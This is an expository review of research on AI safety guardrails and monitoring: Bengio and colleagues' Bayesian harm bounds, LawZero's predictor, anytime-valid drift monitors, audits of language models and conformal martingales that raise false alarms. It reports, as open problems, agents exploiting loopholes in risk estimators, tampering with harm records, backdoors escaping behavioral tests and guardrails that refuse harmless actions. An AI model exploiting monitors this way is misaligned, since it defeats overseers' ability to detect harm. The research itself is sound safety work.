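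In fact the bridge is failing, and the robot was unlucky to hear so few creaks. The guardrail's threshold C is 5 per cent. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.2 on the true theory, α must be below 0.01, so we can use 0.009. Since 0.2 is the smallest prior in the table, this α would work whichever theory were true.

The average risk over the posterior is 1.4 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average would let the robot cross. The rule for independent data picks the theory "worn", which has the largest product of posterior and risk, and also lets the robot cross. It gives a bound of 2 per cent, but the true risk is 10 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound is guaranteed only after N, which has not yet passed. The anytime rule keeps all three theories, uses the highest risk among them and stops the robot.

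Four more crossings without a creak would reduce the posterior probability of the "failing" theory to 0.7 per cent. The guardrail would then drop that theory and let the robot cross, which would be a mistake if the bridge is failing. In that case, the chance that the guardrail ever drops the true theory is at most 5 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler anytime bound that doesn't require a set of plausible theories. This bound is the largest product of posterior and risk, divided by δP(τ*). Here it is 80 per cent, which is correct but of little use, and in other cases it can exceed 100 per cent.

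### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested four guardrails on a bandit problem with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, and an arm's mean reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list. Rewards vary around the mean with a variance of 1. If a reward exceeds the mean reward of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The agent picks arms at random but favours those it expects to give higher rewards.

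One guardrail used the rule for independent data, although these data are not independent, and another used the anytime rule. A third averaged the risk over the posterior. The fourth used the true risk, which is unavailable in practice, as a standard of comparison. Each ran for 10,000 episodes at several thresholds.

Neither the cheating guardrail nor the averaging one had any deaths when the threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 10 per cent, however, even the cheating guardrail had a moderately high death rate. Mean rewards are whole numbers, so an arm whose mean is two below the best explodes 2.3 per cent of the time, and the guardrail allows it because that is under the threshold. An agent that pulled this arm 25 times would have a 44 per cent chance of dying.

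The experiment measured deaths and mean reward, but not how often each guardrail refused needlessly. The cheating guardrail never refuses an arm whose true risk is within the threshold, so how much less reward another guardrail earns is a rough measure of its needless refusals. The test also favours the method because there are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. A computer can therefore calculate the posterior exactly, and the true list always has a nonzero prior probability.

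### Prior weight and excessive caution

Outside such a test, the set of theories may not include the true one. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can happen then. If the system gives prior weight to only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails by the same margin, it becomes almost certain of each in turn, infinitely often. They note that with independent data the posterior will normally settle on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory that predicts the observations well may still be badly wrong about harm.

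The other answer is a very broad prior, but this can require a very small α. Suppose the set contains all computer programs and each extra bit of length halves the prior. If the true theory takes 100 bits, then with δ = 0.05, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so theories with almost no support can block an action. For example, the theory that the bridge will collapse on the thousandth crossing fits 999 safe crossings perfectly, so it could block the next one.

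Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit the data, however much is collected, and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest letting a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, an approach Ebtekar and Cohen later developed.

### Computing the posterior

A co-author's 2024 forum post, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, concedes that obtaining the posterior is the hard part. It describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

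Bengio hopes to train neural networks to approximate the posterior. More computing power would improve the approximation without more data, so the guardrail could improve as AI systems grow more powerful. But the guardrail must also find the most cautious plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action, and Bengio and colleagues expect the set of plausible theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior.

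Approximating the posterior also undermines the guarantee that the bound holds for all actions at once. An agent gains nothing by searching for actions that the guardrail will allow if the posterior is exact, but when it is approximate, a search through many actions tends to find those whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent may learn to exploit such loopholes in the risk estimator, and they leave the problem unsolved.

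### Defining and recording harm

The theorems treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. If people describe harm in ordinary language, Bengio and colleagues propose that the system keep several interpretations of the description, each with its own probability, so that it doesn't commit to a wrong one.

Recording harm accurately is a separate problem. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when someone records harm make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data favours the right one. An agent could then make an action look safe by tampering with the records. Bengio and colleagues propose to count tampering itself as harm. The guardrail could then try to block the first instance, before any false record exists.

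### From single actions to a total

Even a perfect guardrail of this kind limits the risk of one action at a time, and the risks accumulate. In Bengio and colleagues' example, 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk together carry a risk of about 93 per cent.

The anytime bound does allow a limit on the total. If the guardrail uses threshold C_t for action t, then

P(any harm in n actions) ≤ δ + C₁ + … + C_n.

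The total risk is at most δ, which covers the chance that the true theory ever drops out of the plausible set, plus the sum of the thresholds for each action. With δ = 0.05, a hundred actions at a threshold of 0.01 per cent each have a total risk of at most 6 per cent. Limiting lifetime risk makes the problem of excessive caution worse for an agent with no final step, because the thresholds must keep shrinking and the risk of almost any action will eventually exceed them under some plausible theory.

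### LawZero's predictor

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety research. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and its training does not reward it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems.

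The new guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], by a set amount or more. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, whether the risk rises from 1 to 2 per cent or from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The method assumes that withholding is the safe option.

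Both predictions approximate averages over the posterior, so the rule no longer uses the most cautious plausible theory. The safety theorem also measures harm by the posterior instead of the true probabilities. In the bridge example, the average was 1.4 per cent but the true risk was 10 per cent, which would not count as a failure under the theorem. LawZero acknowledges that its argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

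The theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor which systematically understates harm. At every training step,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a chatbot could harm its users only by making all of 10,000 separate misjudgments, each present in 1 per cent of predictors, and these were independent, the dangerous share would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and independence is doubtful because a network that misjudges one manipulative conversation will probably misjudge similar ones. They acknowledge that nobody can compute R_shell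 or C_bad in practice.

This guarantee applies to each training step separately, so it doesn't directly cover a developer who compares many versions and releases a favourite. The 2026 paper also requires the total risk of many acceptable answers to stay within a limit, but doesn't guarantee that it will. This must be checked or assumed for each deployment, and the paper leaves running risk budgets to future work.

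The predictor does not learn continuously either. Its dataset stays fixed during training, and anything observed after release goes into a larger dataset for a later training run. The 2024 bound allows the posterior to change after every observation, but none of the papers on LawZero's research page in November 2026 tests that guardrail on a real AI system.

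## Watching a deployed model for rising error

Even if nobody can reliably estimate an action's risk in advance, as a guardrail must, a developer can still count the errors a model makes after release and raise an alarm when they become too frequent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives such a monitor an anytime guarantee that the probability of it ever raising a false alarm is at most a level the developer chooses beforehand. Like the betting monitor worked by hand earlier, it may still detect that a model has become worse only late, or never.

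### Two bounds and a tolerance

The monitor compares the model's error rate in use with its error rate at release. Nobody knows either rate exactly, so the monitor works with a bound on each:

1. Before release, the developer tests the model on labelled examples that played no part in its training and computes an upper bound U on the error rate. The probability that U is too low is at most δ₁.
2. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase that would not call for action, such as 5 percentage points.
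3. After release, the monitor updates a lower bound L_t on the error rate in use whenever the right answer to another case becomes known. These lower bounds come from a confidence sequence, so the probability that any of them is ever too high is at most δ₂.
4. The alarm rings when L_t exceeds U + ε.

Suppose the error rate in use never exceeds the rate at release by more than ε. The alarm can then ring only if U is too low or some L_t is too high, so

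P(alarm at any t) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂.

If δ₁ and δ₂ are both 2.5 per cent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. An ordinary confidence bound is enough for U because the developer computes it only once. For L_t, the developer could also use ordinary bounds and split the allowed error probability across all the checks, but in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations this gave a much looser bound than betting did.

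An "error" can be any loss with a fixed upper limit, such as a wrong label or a prediction set that omits the correct answer. Correct answers may arrive late, in batches or for only some cases. The tolerance is meant to avoid alarms over harmless changes, which can lead to needless and expensive retraining. For example, the mix of patients in a hospital can change without making a diagnostic model any worse.

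### What the alarm catches

In the main simulation, a model sorts cases into two overlapping classes. At release, 25 per cent of cases belong to the rarer class. The model gets 33 per cent of those wrong but only 6 per cent of the others, for an overall error rate of 12.7 per cent. The overall rate rises as the rarer class becomes more common. If the tolerance is a rise of 5 points, the shift counts as harmful once that class makes up more than about 44 per cent of cases.

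Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled examples to compute U, which put it about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. The alarm threshold was therefore near 20.2 per cent, although the increase becomes harmful at 17.7 per cent. If the rarer class settles at between 44 and 53 per cent of cases, the error rate has risen by more than the tolerance but is still below the threshold, so the monitor will probably never raise an alarm, however long it runs. More labelled examples before release would narrow this gap. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested 20 class mixes, with 250 runs per mix and up to 2,000 cases per run. Worse shifts triggered the alarm more often and after fewer cases.

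They also tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. A small network trained on clean handwritten digits handled some corruptions, but moving the digits within the frame, probably the mildest change to a human eye, consistently set off an alarm that tolerated a 10-point rise in error. In another test, prediction sets built for 90 per cent coverage faced three levels of artificial fog, and only the thickest consistently reduced coverage by more than 5 points.

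### When the average lags behind the model

If the data drift, L_t bounds the average error rate since release. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a drift in which the rarer class started at 25 per cent of cases and grew by 10 points after every 200 cases, up to 85 per cent. The monitor consistently detected the drift. However, the model's current error rate passes the permitted 17.7 per cent at case 401, while the average since release doesn't pass it until about case 945. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so an alarm would count as false.

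*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current rate instead. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss on the next case, given everything so far, never exceeds a fixed limit. The monitor multiplies its wealth after each case, as in the earlier worked example, but adjusts its stake based on past errors. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, this one doesn't assume that the cases are independent, so it is better suited to a model that learns from its users.

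One of their tests used satellite images of the same places over 16 years. They trained a model on the first 11 years and monitored its prediction sets on the last five. Of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, theirs had the shortest detection delays. Comparing the observed average error directly with the limit was faster, but it raised too many false alarms.

Their bound on the delay grows in proportion to the time before the change, because a long period of good performance reduces the wealth that the monitor needs to raise an alarm. They shorten the delay by using only recent observations, such as the last 50 or 365, but acknowledge that this makes false alarms more likely.

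### Limiting false alarms on average

Engineers have long had another way to stop a good record from slowing detection: they give the gambler more money. In the CUSUM method, which dates from 1954, the gambler's wealth returns to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1. In the Shiryaev–Roberts method, she receives one new unit before every bet. If M_n is her wealth after n observations and B_n is the factor by which the n-th bet multiplies it, the rules are

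CUSUM: M_n = B_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: M_n = B_n × (M_{n−1} + 1).

A gambler who keeps receiving new money will normally get rich eventually even if the null hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm. These methods instead guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend both methods to data whose exact distribution nobody knows. An e-detector is a non-negative process M that satisfies

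E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ, as long as nothing has changed.

The Shiryaev–Roberts gambler has put in n units by step n and cannot expect to make a profit, so her wealth is an e-detector. CUSUM wealth is never larger than hers, so it is also an e-detector. If the alarm sounds when an e-detector M reaches A, the alarm time τ satisfies E[τ] ≥ E[M_τ] ≥ A, so the average run length is at least A. The proof doesn't require independent or identically distributed observations. Ramdas and colleagues describe e-detectors as the first methods with a proven average run length for many problems of this type.

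Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had been losing by more than a point a game on average. They set the average run length to 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, and used the method to detect when the team began winning by more than a point a game on average. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James rejoined the team.

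The average run length is an on-average guarantee, so it doesn't rule out frequent early alarms. If half of all monitors raise an alarm at the first answer and the other half run for 20,000 answers, the mean is still about 10,000.

### Delay over a long deployment

Shin and colleagues point out that a designer can restart the betting and still limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm if the starting sums for all the restarts add up to at most 1. But later restarts then begin with very little money, so the delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and no single limit on the average delay holds however late the change comes.

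The monitor worked by hand earlier shows the size of these effects. Suppose the model fails on exactly the permitted 1 per cent of answers for a long time, then on 5 per cent. Dividing the logarithm of the required growth by the monitor's growth rate of 0.0413 per answer gives these approximate delays:

| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Delay if the change comes after 10,000 answers | After 1,000,000 answers |
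| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bet from the start, alarm at 20 | 5% chance of ever having one | 6,000 answers | 590,000 answers |
| Restart at each step j with 1/[j(j+1)], alarm at 20 | 5% chance of ever having one | 520 answers | 740 answers |
| Restart at each step with 1, alarm at 10,000 | One per 10,000 answers on average | 220 answers | 220 answers |

The last monitor is the fastest, but it may raise about a hundred false alarms over a million answers. That is acceptable if each alarm only prompts an engineer to check a sample of answers, but probably not if it shuts down a hospital's system. Raising the monitor's threshold to 1,000,000 would reduce this to about one false alarm per million answers and increase the delay to only about 335 answers.

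In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on three real datasets with harmful changes, averaging over 200 runs on each. With a 1 per cent limit on the chance of any false alarm, Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor took an average of 475, 608 and 813 observations to detect the change in the errors of ordinary prediction sets. A version with an average run length of 20,000 took 111, 157 and 188. This version starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of the tests does, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of observations.

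Average delay is not always a meaningful measure. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) considers monitors that have no fixed limit and must detect a change from any behaviour to any other. If the change comes at the start, all the data come from the new behaviour, so the monitor can't distinguish them from data with no change. A monitor whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α will then never raise an alarm with probability at least 1 − α, so its average delay is infinite.

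### Alarms for any change in the data

A conformal test martingale bets against exchangeability, so it can raise an alarm even if the error rate has not risen. It scores how strange each observation is, as conformal prediction does, and computes a conformal p-value, roughly the share of observations so far that were at least as strange. If the observations are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A simple bet against that even spread multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p after each observation. A strange observation with p = 0.01 then raises the wealth by 49 per cent, and an ordinary one with p = 0.99 lowers it by 49 per cent. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm as before.

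Podkopaev and Ramdas found several weaknesses in such monitors. When the error rate in their simulation was 26 per cent from the first observation, twice the rate at release, the martingales failed to detect the increase because they compared new data only with other new data. They also responded in much the same way to slow drift whether or not it was harmful. After a sudden change, a martingale's wealth may rise for a while, then fall as the changed data accumulate and no longer look unusual.

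Prinster and colleagues start from a calibration set collected before release, which removes the first weakness. Their method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, to avoid alarms over harmless changes. For example, if a hospital begins to see more young patients, the monitor compares each new case mainly with earlier young patients. A neural network trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones estimates the weights. A second martingale tracks only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they change. If both martingales eventually raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data. If only the main one does, the relation between inputs and right answers has probably changed.

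One experiment introduced a shift into medical spending data that made the prediction sets cover the truth more often than before. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. In another experiment, on brightened photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm when the change was mild or moderate, but raised one when it was severe.

With a 1 per cent limit on the chance of any false alarm, the weighted martingales detected harmful changes after about 116, 190 and 173 observations on the three datasets, several times faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor with the same limit. But the two monitors test different claims. The weighted martingales raise an alarm about any unexplained change, so someone must still find out whether the model has become worse.

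The guarantee for the weighted method also needs more assumptions. It assumes that the estimated weights are correct, so a poor estimate can set off the alarm. The general theorem also requires that a new observation may depend on which observations came before it but not on their order. Early versions of the paper left out this condition, and Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with only three observations. The type of shift in their experiments satisfies the condition, but a model that updates its parameters after every answer might not, because the order of training examples usually affects what a network learns.

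### Monitoring without right answers

A bank may not know for years whether a loan decision was right. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) therefore train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs. The second model's predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank most of the bad cases above most of the good ones. Using labelled data, they choose a cutoff on the predicted error that picks out many of the bad cases while keeping false picks below 20 per cent. After release, the monitor uses a confidence sequence to track the share of cases above the cutoff and raises an alarm when that share has clearly grown.

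The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that, on average since release, good cases have not landed above the cutoff more often than they did in the labelled data. Nobody can check this without the right answers, though Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests. Missed alarms may be the larger problem. If the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change, the share of cases above the cutoff doesn't change, and the monitor raises no alarm however many errors the model makes.

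They tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets and counted an alarm as correct if the method would also have raised it using the true errors. It caught 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. Feeding the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor caught 67 per cent, with 41 per cent of alarms false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. They trained income-prediction models on 2014 census data from single US states and tested them on other states and later years. The method caught 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, compared with 1 per cent for the direct approach. It caught them about 430 cases after they began, on average, and 2 per cent of its alarms were false.

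### Auditors who choose their cases

A monitor of the overall error rate can miss a serious failure in a small group. If errors jump from 10 to 60 per cent in a group that makes up 5 per cent of cases, the overall rate rises by only 2.5 points, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. An auditor can search for such groups by choosing each test case based on earlier results, but ordinary statistical methods are not valid for cases chosen this way.

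In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test two opposing claims with separate e-processes. The first is that the model's accuracy reaches a target in every group above a minimum size, such as 5 per cent of cases. The second is that, within m cases, the auditor's search will settle on groups where accuracy is below the target. The model fails the audit if the evidence refutes the first claim and passes if it refutes the second. At most one of the claims can be true, so the two tests don't have to split the allowed error rate.

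An audit can end early only if the model fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before case m, no valid test can refute an auditor's false claim more often than the test's permitted false-positive rate, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still succeed with the rest of the budget.

In one experiment, auditors used graduate-level science questions to test a simulated model that had been given a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases to expose the weakness. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed it and passed the model. Those passes accurately report what the audits found, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the model is sound. A pass is evidence of general reliability only if the auditor would eventually have found any weakness that exists.

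They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across categories. An adaptive auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on those with low agreement.

### Comparing two versions of a language model

For a language model, a change in behaviour may matter more than a wrong answer. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to the original model and a changed one, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet that the two models differ. For scores b and b′ from the original and the changed model, each prompt multiplies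 the wealth by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/e^ε,

where φ is the network's current function and ε is the permitted difference between the two distributions of scores. The values of φ stay between −1/2 and 1/2, so a single prompt can never double the wealth, and an alarm at 20 takes at least five prompts.

They removed the safety training from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested ten checkpoints of each. The test detected even the least changed checkpoints of Llama 3 within 2,000 prompts almost 80 per cent of the time, and it raised false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of runs on unchanged models. When comparing translation quality, it distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 on ordinary tasks, one version became more toxic than one that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less.

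The test can miss a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only on rare inputs that the prompts may not include. It also needs a reliable scoring program, which nobody yet has for behaviour such as deception. But unless the model changes after every conversation, a developer can run the test before releasing an update, so that bad answers reach testers instead of users.

### The failures a monitor absorbs

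A monitor that counts users' bad outcomes cannot prevent the first one, and it usually raises an alarm only after several. If the permitted failure rate is 1 per cent, a monitor that raised an alarm at the first failure would keep its false-alarm probability below 5 per cent for only five answers. The monitor in the example worked by hand needs at least two failures to raise an alarm, and about four on average if the true failure rate is 5 per cent from the start.

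The total is larger if the model deteriorates late. If the error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent after 10,000 answers, the delays in the table mean about 300 further failures for the single bet, 26 for the shrinking restarts and 11 for the monitor that limits only the average run length. If the rise comes after a million answers, the figures are about 30,000, 37 and 11.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor also needs a minimum number of errors before it can raise an alarm. Their simulation set the alarm line at 20.2 per cent. With that line, a 2.5 per cent chance that the lower bound is ever too high, and stakes capped at half the maximum, as in one of their settings, each error multiplies the wealth by at most 2.98. The wealth must reach 40, so even a model that gets every case wrong from the start makes at least four errors before the alarm. They processed the data in batches of 50, which would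 raise this minimum to 50 errors. In the tests by Prinster and colleagues, the same monitor took 475 to 813 observations to detect a harmful change. Even at the 10 per cent miss rate those prediction sets were allowed, that is 48 to 81 misses.

Late feedback adds to all these figures. If a model gives 100 answers a day and each outcome takes 30 days to emerge, 3,000 answers go out before the monitor can count the first failure. At a 5 per cent failure rate, about 150 of those answers are failures.

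## A monitor that raised false alarms in every run

A limit on false alarms holds only if the data satisfy the assumptions behind it. Two studies examined a conformal test martingale, a monitor that bets against exchangeability, on data that violated those assumptions. Its alarms changed how a forecasting system updated itself. Han and Qu (2026) found in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* that the monitor raised an alarm in every run on real data. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes and tried several remedies in *The Premise Is the Problem*.

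### A learner and a monitor that share their feedback

The system uses one of three forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5, whose weights stay frozen. At every step, the model forecasts the next 96 values of a series. An adapter then corrects the forecast by multiplying each value by its own slope and adding its own intercept. The adapter is a Kalman filter, a standard method that revises its estimates after every observation and gives new data more weight when those estimates are uncertain. The researchers ran the system on five public data streams: two of oil temperature in electrical transformers, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. The test periods lasted about 13,000 to 52,000 steps.

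The monitor uses the same errors from which the adapter learns. For each forecast, it computes the score

s = e₁²/S₁ + … + e₉₆²/S₉₆,

where e_h is the error h steps ahead and S_h is the variance the adapter expects that error to have. The monitor ranks the score among the last 250 to get a p-value, then bets that the p-values will be small. When its wealth reaches 20, it raises an alarm, returns to a wealth of 1 and starts a 50-step recovery period, during which the adapter is meant to adjust faster. Outside recovery periods, a separate spike check shrinks the effect of any extreme error or ignores it altogether.

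In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) had already monitored an adapting model through its own outputs, using a betting martingale on them to steer its updates.

If the scores are exchangeable, a textbook conformal test martingale has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor in these studies has no such proven limit, because it forgets old scores, restarts its wealth and relies on variances the adapter is still learning. Han and colleagues therefore also ran the textbook version, which keeps every score and never restarts.

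### Alarms on real and synthetic data

Han and Qu compared three situations:

| Data | Runs with an alarm | Most to expect at 5 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real streams | 135 of 135 | About 7 |
| Independent synthetic scores, no learner | At most 1 of 60 | 3 |
| Synthetic data without drift, full learning loop | 60 of 60 | 3 |

The monitor raised no alarms on independent scores, so its construction alone does not explain the alarms. In the third test, the data were a smooth pattern plus independent noise, with no drift. Each run still had 33 to 42 alarms, the first within 67 steps.

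On the real streams, the monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each run. Some may have followed genuine changes in the data, since Han and Qu call these streams "clean" only because they had not corrupted them. Weather and traffic data are not exchangeable, so the monitor correctly rejected exchangeability, but an operator can't tell from that whether the forecasts have become worse.

The textbook version of the monitor, with its threshold at 20, raised an alarm in all 180 runs. When Han and colleagues increased the threshold to 100 million, the monitor still raised an alarm in all 90 of the runs they replayed. E-detectors, which limit only the average frequency of false alarms, raised alarms on all 405 streams tested. The weighted martingales of Prinster and colleagues also raised alarms on all 180 streams tested, although Han and colleagues had to choose the input features for that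 test themselves.

### A noise estimate that was still settling

To find the cause of the alarms on drift-free data, Han and colleagues ran 22 versions of the simulation, most of which changed one part of the system. The adapter's estimate of the noise in the data was the decisive part. Each of the 11 versions that learned this estimate during monitoring, after the standard warm-up, raised alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed raised alarms in only 1 to 3 of 60.

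The monitor raised alarms because the adapter was getting better at estimating the noise. The estimated noise variance began slightly too high, at about 0.0027, and settled towards the true value of 0.0025. The score divides by the expected variance, so the same errors produced larger scores as the estimate fell, and the average score rose from 90 to the correct value of 96. Each new score therefore tended to exceed most of the previous 250, which gave small p-values.

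The fixed estimate was about three times too high, but a constant error in scale doesn't change how the scores rank, and the p-values depend only on that ranking. Letting the adapter learn for 2,000 steps instead of 500 before monitoring began also removed every alarm.

On the real streams, however, all 45 runs still had an alarm with the noise estimate held fixed, so there had to be another cause.

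### Why overlapping labels break exchangeability

The label for a forecast is the set of 96 true values that follow it. If one forecast covers steps 1 to 96, the next covers steps 2 to 97, so their labels share 95 of their 96 values.

Suppose that the scorer is perfect and the errors at different steps are independent. Let ξ_j be the squared error at step j divided by its true variance. The score of forecast i is then

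s_i = ξ_i + ξ_{i+1} + … + ξ_{i+95}.

The scores s_i and s_{i+k} have 96 − k terms in common if k is below 96, and none otherwise. If each term has variance v, their covariance is (96 − k)v and the variance of each score is 96v, so their correlation is

(96 − k)/96 for k < 96, and 0 for k ≥ 96.

Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 95/96, or about 0.99, while s₁ and s₉₇ are independent. If the sequence were exchangeable, the pairs (s₁, s₂) and (s₁, s₉₇) would have the same joint distribution. The sequence is therefore not exchangeable, even though the scorer is perfect and nothing has changed.

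Because of this overlap, the betting raises false alarms. One simple bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 − p for each p-value, so nine p-values of 0.05 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 28, enough for an alarm. If the p-values were independent, the probability of nine in a row at or below 0.05 would be about 2 in a trillion. But when labels overlap, one high score is usually followed by several nearly as high, because the scores contain almost the same errors.

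Han and colleagues measured the effect on simulated data, varying only the overlap. With a perfect scorer and fresh noise in every label, the textbook martingale reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the program randomly broke ties. With overlapping labels, it reached 20 in 58 or 59 runs. When the adapter was also learning, overlap raised the number of runs that reached 20 from 1 or 2 to 54 or 55.

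Overlap can also cause problems for a monitor whose null hypothesis bounds the chance of failure on the next answer, given everything so far. If a "failure" is a score above some limit, one failure makes another very likely on the next answer, so the null hypothesis can be false even when the long-run failure rate is acceptable.

### How much the learner contributes

The real streams would have caused alarms even without any learning. Han and colleagues scored the frozen models' own errors, and the textbook martingale reached 20 in all 45 runs. For a fairer comparison with the adapter, they also updated the expected variances from the latest 250 errors, and the martingale still reached 20 in 39 runs. Forecast errors tend to persist. If a model's forecast of traffic 48 steps ahead is too low now, the next one probably will be too. Scoring each of the 96 forecast distances separately removed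 the direct overlap, but 73 per cent of the resulting sequences still reached 20. Overlap therefore amplifies an existing dependence between errors. The adapter clearly added to this dependence only on the weather stream.

Learning after release does not by itself rule out a valid guarantee. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor to classifiers that kept adapting to unlabelled data, and reported no false alarms in their tests. But their guarantee assumes that the incoming data are independent, which successive forecasts of a time series are not. Without labels, it also assumes that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough.

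### How the response made errors worse

The false alarms did harm because each one restarted the recovery period, during which the spike check is off. On the weather stream, the adapter's errors rose for a while and then jumped at step 18,536. The monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps during the rise, so the spike check was off when the jump came. With TimesFM 2.5, the mean squared error of the forecast at that step reached about 115,500, compared with 9,800 for the same adapter without a monitor. The average over the whole test rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, all six runs diverged, meaning the error passed a preset limit and the researchers stopped the run.

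An alarm in the adapter multiplied the filter's uncertainty about its corrections by four, raised the assumed rate of change tenfold, and changed how quickly the filter forgot old data. In Han and colleagues' tests, multiplying the uncertainty was enough to reproduce the divergence. Across 450 runs, some with deliberately corrupted labels, removing only that step reduced the number that diverged from 60 to 1.

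The worst damage came from one event in one stream, and it required the adapter to receive all 96 true values immediately, which is impossible in practice because they lie in the future. When the labels arrived 96 steps late, only 2 of 450 runs diverged. Even then, the monitored adapter had a higher error on the weather stream than the unmonitored one in all 20 repetitions with each model. The response was meant to speed up adaptation, but it did not. In a synthetic test with known changes, the adapter took an average of 128 to 155 steps to recover with the monitor, and 95 to 128 without it.

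Under two realistic feedback schedules, the adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. But the monitoring problem also occurs with better methods. Another method, ORCA, improved on the frozen models in all 12 comparisons outside the weather stream with delayed labels, yet its errors still drove the textbook martingale past 20 in every run.

Responses can also harm other kinds of adapting model. Lim, Hwang and Lee (*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026) studied image classifiers that an operator periodically resets to their original weights. Each full reset discards what the classifier has learned, so its accuracy drops abruptly and takes time to recover. They got better results by resetting only the layers nearest the output, and only when the predictions began to concentrate on a few classes.

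### A lasting change that adaptation hid

The adapter could also hide a change the operator would want to know about. Starting 60 per cent of the way through each test, Han and colleagues shifted all the true values by a fixed amount. Outside the weather stream, the adapter's scores rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times their earlier level over the next 96 steps, then fell back to roughly their earlier level or below. The frozen models' scores stayed 14 to 17 times higher for at least 2,000 steps.

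The original monitor gave no useful warning of the shift. With immediate labels, it raised an alarm within 96 steps of the shift in 54 per cent of runs, but 53 per cent of its ordinary alarms also came within 96 steps of the previous alarm.

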